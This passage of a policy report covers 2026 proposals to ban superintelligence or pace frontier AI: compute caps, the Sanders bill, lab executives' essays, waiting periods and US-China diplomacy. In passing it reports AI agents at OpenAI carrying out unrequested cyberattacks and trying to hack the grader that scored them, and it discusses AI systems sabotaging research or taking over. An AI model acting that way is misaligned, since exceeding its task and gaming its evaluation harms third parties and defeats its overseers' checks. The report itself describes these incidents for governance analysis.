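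People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A court could also dissolve companies that broke the rules, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". By contrast, Ganglani notes that the heaviest fine under the European AI Act is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Prison sentences are likely to deter executives more than fines, which a rich company can budget for.

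Severe penalties also make a vague definition harder to defend. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Engineers can check a FLOP count much more easily than they can predict whether a future model will surpass people in most domains, so the parts of the bill that use the threshold of 10^25 operations would be easier to defend in court than the permanent ban.

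An American court cannot dissolve a Chinese company, so outside the United States the bill relies on diplomacy, export controls and cooperation with allies. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders wanted Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an agreement, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had done on nuclear weapons. Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would keep its lead.

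Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, called for a more measured approach, though it praised the sponsors. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

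Britain has a bill with the same aim (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 8 September 2026). A British ban would matter mainly because Google DeepMind is based in London, but Britain alone could not stop DeepMind's American parent from moving the work elsewhere.

### Banning an outcome or limiting an input

The two kinds of rule disagree about two groups of models.

| | Training run above the compute cap | Training run below the compute cap |
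|---|---|---|
| **Produces superintelligence** | Both rules forbid it | Only the outcome ban forbids it |
| **Produces anything else** | Only the cap forbids it | Both rules allow it |

In 2025, a worldwide cap of 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden all 33 models that Epoch AI had found above that level. An outcome ban, which forbids superintelligence itself, would have forbidden none of them, because none was superintelligent. Supporters of a cap should worry that, as training methods improve, developers could train a superintelligence with less compute than the cap allows. An outcome ban has no compute threshold to update, so a superintelligence trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2035 would be as illegal as one trained with 10^28 FLOP in 2027.

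The ban is difficult to apply before the prohibited system exists. Inspectors could test saved copies of a model during a training run, but they might miss an ability that only appeared after further training. The sponsors tried to address this with the phrase "can easily be modified" in their first summary. However, to prove that a model could easily become superintelligent, a tester might have to modify it and so build the system the law prohibits.

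Prosecutors could also act early by charging a company with attempting to break the law, since the sponsors' summary says attempts would be punishable. Several companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, which would be useful evidence, but they would presumably stop saying so once the law passed. A developer might also reach superintelligence without aiming for it, in which case prosecutors would find no plan to build it.

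With a compute cap, inspectors can intervene while the chips are still running, without needing a theory of intelligence. However, a company with good evidence that its model is harmless still has to stop at the cap. Under a ban on superintelligence itself, that company could continue, but so could a reckless one that sincerely believed its next model would fall just short of superintelligence.

### How campaigners combine them

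MIRI's proposed agreement links a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence most directly. It treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the model could do.

ControlAI also puts the prohibition first, but would enforce it through training licences instead of an absolute ceiling. The Sanders bill would let the government act against a company that exceeded the compute limit during the pause, without having to claim that the model was superintelligent. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify how its ban would be enforced, so someone can support the ban without supporting any limit on compute. The more detailed proposals keep compute limits, but mainly as a way to enforce the ban.

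## 2026: laboratory staff and chief executives ask for slower development

Before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, people at the companies it would restrict had begun asking for slower development. They called this "pacing", meaning slowing AI's improvement without stopping it. Most of the mechanisms they discussed would still let a company train a model of any size, as long as it waited, accepted outside checks or used most of its chips for other work.

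### The option to stop

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published the paper that described Claude's growing share of Anthropic's programming. In its last pages, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

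In the racing game described earlier, a developer with these preferences stops once it trusts the others to stop. Anthropic thought that a company pausing alone would do little except change who was in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes. MIRI's draft covers most of this but gives no criteria for ending the halt.

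Scientific American reported that some researchers were wary, partly because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. A company that promises to pause if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees, so the researchers had reason to wait for a commitment that required a sacrifice sooner.

### What 1,224 employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. The signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 of them and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed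 the text. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and fears that it could kill everyone.)

The employees wanted a working way to slow AI development, but left open when to use it and how much to slow down, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked laboratories to stop at once. People who want MIRI's ceiling and people who would never accept one could both sign the employees' letter, since either group might want a way to check what rival companies and countries are doing. The employees' letter was mainly about automated AI research, which the companies believed might be close.

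Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, inspection alone would not help, so the letter makes more sense if the companies would honour a slowdown they could verify. Their public statements suggest that they would, but such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had a chance to win.

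### Plan A, and what America could do alone

Earlier in July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040*. In this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Plan A would make all AI research public and refit chips so that they could run models but not train them. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on nuclear strategy, because the group worries about the overhang that would exist if the agreement collapsed.

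Such an agreement would take time to negotiate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter, therefore set out four options the United States could adopt alone. The group calls the options tentative and says it spent less than a week on them.

Under the **all compute on customers** proposal, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers with existing models. Any chips not used for this would stand idle, so frontier training would stop. This amounts to a pause, and the government could impose it with almost no preparation. Companies could still generate training data in advance, and their human researchers could keep making models cheaper to run. The group regards the proposal as a stopgap.

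The proposal would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for open safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data, because either would allow compute reserved for customers to produce training data.

Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, so the group would instead make companies publish the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But safety researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best methods for fear of leaking them. The group suggests starting at about 5 per cent and allowing some exceptions.

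**Only older models for AI research.** A company could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then get new models before the company's own researchers could use them. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It would have the largest effect if AI systems were greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt this will happen might accept the rule as harmless.

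Under a limit on assessed risk, outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the danger from its work over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the total would reach about 40 per cent after 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). The group considers 40 per cent roughly what the United States could achieve alone, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. It admits that the limit is far higher than the American standard for aircraft, which allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It is hard to imagine a government announcing such a limit.

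In August the group thought a well-run version of this fourth option would be ideal. By the end of November its blog was arguing against a similar option, in which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe before deploying it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under pressure would probably approve dangerous models. Waiting for a dangerous model also means slowing down only when the danger is already close.

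### A share of the chips or the size of a run

The floors and a compute cap restrict different things. Suppose a company owns a data centre the size of Colossus 2 and uses its whole 5 per cent for one training run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would pass the 10^25 FLOP limit in the Sanders bill in about four days and reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 in just under 13 months. The floors would permit a run of either length, but the company would have nothing left for experiments until it ended. A cap would forbid any run above its limit but let the company use all its chips for smaller ones.

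The floors should slow progress more than a cap would if progress comes mostly from many experiments and from AI systems that help with research. A cap protects better if the danger comes from one exceptionally large model.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the floors into a single cap of 15 per cent on the share of its compute that a company may spend on capability research. The company in the paper's example starts at 64 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

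A limit set as a share of a company's chips rises as the company adds more. If its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate cited earlier for the world as a whole, 15 per cent of the stock would equal 64 per cent of the original stock after about 15 months. A fixed FLOP ceiling does not rise in this way, although better training methods weaken both kinds of limit.

Larsen and Dean would enforce the share by having companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every form of pacing needs such accounts, even a rule that restricts only which models researchers may use. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An inspector enforcing a FLOP ceiling would need much the same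 records.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would shift compute only after a company's automated research crossed a danger threshold. This would spare companies a slowdown that may prove unnecessary, but it depends on choosing the right threshold beforehand.

### The swarm at OpenAI

That summer, a large group of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. People call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data). In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

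Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Dario Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same goals might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this. He said milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this incident had been its own.

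His other reason for slowing down was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported his call for a slower pace.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense at the time, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra months. He compared looking for dangerous behaviour in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises in them. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

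This is a fair criticism of a six-month pause meant for safety research. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's or Miotti's plans, which were meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. It also supports MIRI's critics, who want to study more capable models while they still can.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

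In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

Embedded evaluators could check far more than a FLOP count, for instance how a company trains its models and whether it ignores warnings. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with this access would be enough to enforce pacing within the United States. It wants devices attached to the hardware to enforce pacing between countries, because a government can deceive or obstruct inspectors in ways a company cannot.

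For the international step, Amodei describes a ladder of agreements and compares them to limits on missiles. Anthropic had assessed that comparison in June. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites, shows that rivals can verify such limits. But the inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many lawful uses, and a country that secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead.

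Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. A cap would address a separate matter by limiting the size of the next model, even if the companies wanted a larger one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "police yourselves",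 press ahead and project optimism.

Amodei welcomed the accord because it called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It could also help with stricter rules later, since auditors who already know a company's systems could check compliance with a compute limit sooner than newcomers could. But it does very little to slow development, because an audit can establish that a company followed its own procedures, and the company may do so while training the largest model yet.

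### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), in which he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe the last of these.

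In June, Amodei's company had said it would probably pause if its rivals verifiably did so. The June paper treated a verified pause as hard to arrange but probably good, whereas Amodei now said he did not want one. The tone had changed, but the two statements are compatible, since a company can want the ability to pause and hope never to use it.

The essay outlines a law built on five principles:

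1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
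5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

Under these principles the government could block a commercial release, an internal training run or a company's own use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a set procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. This is close to the licensing that ControlAI and Sanders want, except that Amodei's regulator would have to justify blocking a run, while ControlAI's would have to approve a large run before it could begin.

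For the fifth principle, Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on research compute, but Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Unlike a cap, such a rule lets a careful company go ahead. It also requires someone to decide how much safety is enough for a given level of capability, and Westover thinks nobody can yet judge that well.

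### Fourteen days, and six weeks

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

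Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular security incident had prompted the delay.

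Two analyses published within days estimated how much the waiting periods would delay AI development. Lifland calculated how much later AI would be able to fully automate AI research and do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculated the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
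|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is still longer than a single wait, because the wait applies to each new model. Even so, Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

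Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. He assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

By the same method, the six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continued during the delay. This suggests that a short freeze on large runs would not slow AI much if research continued. It is weak evidence about the effect of a lasting cap, which would prevent the larger run altogether. It is also not a fair test of Anthropic's decision, since the company wanted the six weeks for security and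 alignment work.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a waiting period with a cap on research compute. They write that the cap acts at once, whereas the waiting period does more in the long run. They slightly prefer the cap if governments will accept only one.

### A limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

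Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, also quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. On this view, some limit has to remain even after researchers have solved alignment, whereas MIRI's team would consider lifting its limit at that point.

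Yet the same essay calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The Sanders bill would forbid any system that surpasses people in most domains, whereas OpenAI would allow superintelligence and regulate how far ahead of people it gets. To apply such a limit, officials would need a scale that measures both people and machines. They also could not measure a model until it was finished, a problem that a FLOP ceiling avoids.

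### Too weak, or too vague

Anthropic's strategy rests on what Amodei calls a "race to the top", the idea that rivals will copy a leading company's good safety practices if these attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take an interest in it.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic also races toward superintelligence to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to race too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's own "top" "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied it would still be unsafe. He does support parts of the proposed law. Like Amodei, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal law.

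Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

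Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, published *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) twelve days before the two executives' essays. He complains that nobody knows what pacing means and warns that, until that changes, opponents will attack ideas nobody holds and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive. He distinguishes three approaches: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He would use all three in sequence.

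Leicht opposes a pause, which he thinks would leave the world worse off when development resumed. He argues that even people who want fast progress should support pacing, because a frightened government might otherwise take control of the technology from the industry. If politicians have to act before anyone has worked out the details, he expects them to take blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers.

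Amodei's second essay partly answers this complaint, because its 60-day waiting period is a definite rule. The rule's key terms still need definitions, especially "significantly" more capable. A compute cap limits an input, and Leicht considers such limits easy to measure and easy to game. Several groups have already drafted legal texts for a compute cap, which a government in a hurry could find more useful than a better proposal that hasn't been drafted.

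## The objection that a global ceiling is unrealistic

A draft treaty is useful to a government only if its rivals sign too. Critics have doubted that rivals would sign since the first weeks after the 2023 pause letter. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, wrote on Twitter that nobody could realistically stop every team from building larger models without government intervention, which he opposed. Bill Gates told Reuters that he did not understand who was supposed to stop, or whether every country would agree. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

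Schmidt objected to a unilateral halt. A ceiling that bound Chinese companies equally would answer his objection if China accepted it and complied, and later critics focused on that condition. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, noted that Anthropic's June paper never mentions China when discussing a slowdown, although China may be the greatest barrier to one. He still thought a slowdown was worth attempting. In September, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quoted Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. She considered a slowdown possible "in theory", but called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" because of "the current state of the world". By the end of November, Amodei, who wants slower development, was also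 calling a halt "infeasible".

People who call a ceiling unrealistic may mean that rival governments will not agree, that inspectors could not catch cheats, that companies and investors would block the rule, or that voters do not care enough to make governments adopt it. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

### Beijing and Washington

China signed the declaration at the British summit in 2023, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed a more pragmatic approach to AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what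 they left unresolved* were unsure whether the new channels would prove useful.

In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Beijing rejected the call within two days. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper the global governance of AI (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Amodei had made his call easy to reject, because the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

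Chinese suspicion of compute limits also has older grounds. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting hardware. It first became popular among people worried about AI alignment, and American policymakers later saw China as its most important target. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a proposed ceiling is another chip sanction. The experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. But a common ceiling would treat China better than Amodei's package does, because Chinese developers could train models as large as any American company's, if they could get the chips.

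On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

Expectations were therefore low when Xi arrived in Washington later that month. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that an agreement was "a long way" off because the two governments had not settled which models to test or how. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from fellows at CEPA, a think tank. One fellow, Kevin Allison, saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was slightly more hopeful and advised against counting the two leaders out.

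Allison's forecast was accurate. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

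Seven weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. It suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

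An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, say, a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese networks, but it would not limit anyone's training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on strategic missiles nine years later.

Trump's tone shifted during the autumn. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported from a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. At the summit, Xi asked the United States and China to address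 security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi also wanted countries to keep technology development open, so he seems unlikely to propose a ceiling.

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China together. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both countries, to seek a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not a limit on training compute. The United Nations offers a wider forum, and all 193 member states took part in its first AI dialogue in Geneva in July. The next session is in May 2027, according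 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. But a ceiling depends far more on the few countries that have or make the chips than on the other 180 or so.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that the two main powers will not agree to a ceiling soon, but it is harder to say how long that will last. Scott Singer argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that Beijing's refusal probably reflects its rivalry with Washington and could change if Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, thinks either government would frantically try to stop a self-improving system that had gone wrong. Both arguments require leaders to fear their own models more than the other side's. Many strategists do not, including those at NIPP, an American defence think tank that considers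 independent, cutting-edge AI essential to a great power for economic and military reasons (NIPP, 2026).

### What earlier treaties achieved

Rivals have limited dangerous technologies before, usually after years of talks.

| Treaty | Limit | First proposal or talks | In force | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty** | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | 1958 | 1963 | Each country's own sensors |
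| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Five countries may keep nuclear weapons; other members may not acquire them | 1958 | 1970 | IAEA inspections of civilian nuclear material |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | No development, production or stockpiling of biological weapons | 1968 | 1975 | No inspections |
| **START** | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side | 1982 | 1994 | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |

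The START treaty is the closest model for a numerical ceiling. Satellites could see missile silos but not the warheads inside the missiles, so the negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted the missiles. A compute cap likewise limits something inspectors can count in place of the thing people fear. American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, much as MIRI wants inspectors to track chips from the factory.

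The comparison with START is weaker when it comes to change over time. A missile built in 1991 did not gain warheads each year, whereas developers get more capability from each FLOP each year. START also took nine years to negotiate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would become about two million times larger in that time, and a limit based on the frontier at the start of the talks would be useless by the end.

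Negotiators can move much faster after a scare. The final talks on the nuclear test ban lasted ten days in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They succeeded partly because they left out underground tests, for which the United States wanted inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. Governments could likewise start with a high ceiling on AI training compute, which satellites and chip records can largely check, and leave a lower one for later. The investor Albert Wenger recommends a "coarse but verifiable" agreement between the United States and China for similar reasons on his blog, Continuations. A high ceiling would do little for people who think a model trained below it could be fatal.

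The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason not to be too confident that a global ceiling would fail. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The treaty was not the only reason, since many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty could still slow the spread of weapons to other countries in the meantime, but a compute ceiling that China ignored for that long would have failed.

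The IAEA's inspectors also had to learn from failure. For two decades they mainly checked the material that countries declared, and they didn't uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol giving inspectors wider access, but countries may choose whether to accept it.

AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few countries can make the best ones and large sites are hard to hide. But unlike a missile in a silo, a data centre can earn money by serving customers. Missile limits also left both sides able to retaliate, so a few hidden missiles changed little, whereas a developer who trained in secret during a pause could take the lead. Amodei applies the missile comparison to a milder measure, a speed limit on self-improvement, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic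 advantage. A government that stopped completely at a ceiling would give up more, so it would want better inspection than START provided.

Even nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed only on general language about nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). If leaders cannot agree to limit weapons that their officials have counted for half a century, they will not find it easier to limit chips.

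### Catching a cheat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

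This counts against any plan that relies on whistleblowers. So many people knew the secret that the earlier calculation would predict a report almost at once. But the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and in a police state they do not. Most of them also see only their own part of the work. The convention had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about a treaty that has them. The failure does show that a government can sign a treaty while expanding the programme the treaty bans.

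The strength of the sceptics' case depends on how high the ceiling is. The claim that inspectors could not catch cheats is strong against MIRI's low ceiling, which a hidden site could exceed within days, but considerably weaker against Aguirre's higher one. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, sceptics also argue that governments may refuse inspection equipment that could leak their secrets.

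Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the international body that sets standards against money laundering, argues that perfect verification is impossible and unnecessary. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she reasons that a government will comply if cheating is likely enough to be found and the penalty is large enough. If inspectors catch three cheats in ten, for example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the penalty is more than about 2.3 times the gain (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Governments could impose such a penalty when the gain is an ordinary commercial advantage. If the gain is lasting military superiority, it is difficult to think of a penalty large enough, and inspectors would need to catch nearly everyone.

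Wagman wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a growing share of AI research or an unusual rise in the use of chips, and on which work would then slow or pause, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Governments might accept this more readily because it would not restrict them until a warning sign appeared. But they would have to agree that it had appeared just when each was most afraid of falling behind, whereas a fixed ceiling leaves less to argue about.

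### Companies and investors

Frontier companies have strong reasons to resist a ceiling. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share sales that could break records, though Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI had put off its sale for the year while it worked on safety. Wenger, who favours an agreement, concedes that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, but argues that a managed fall now would be better than a larger one after more borrowing. Politicians may not find that persuasive in an election year.

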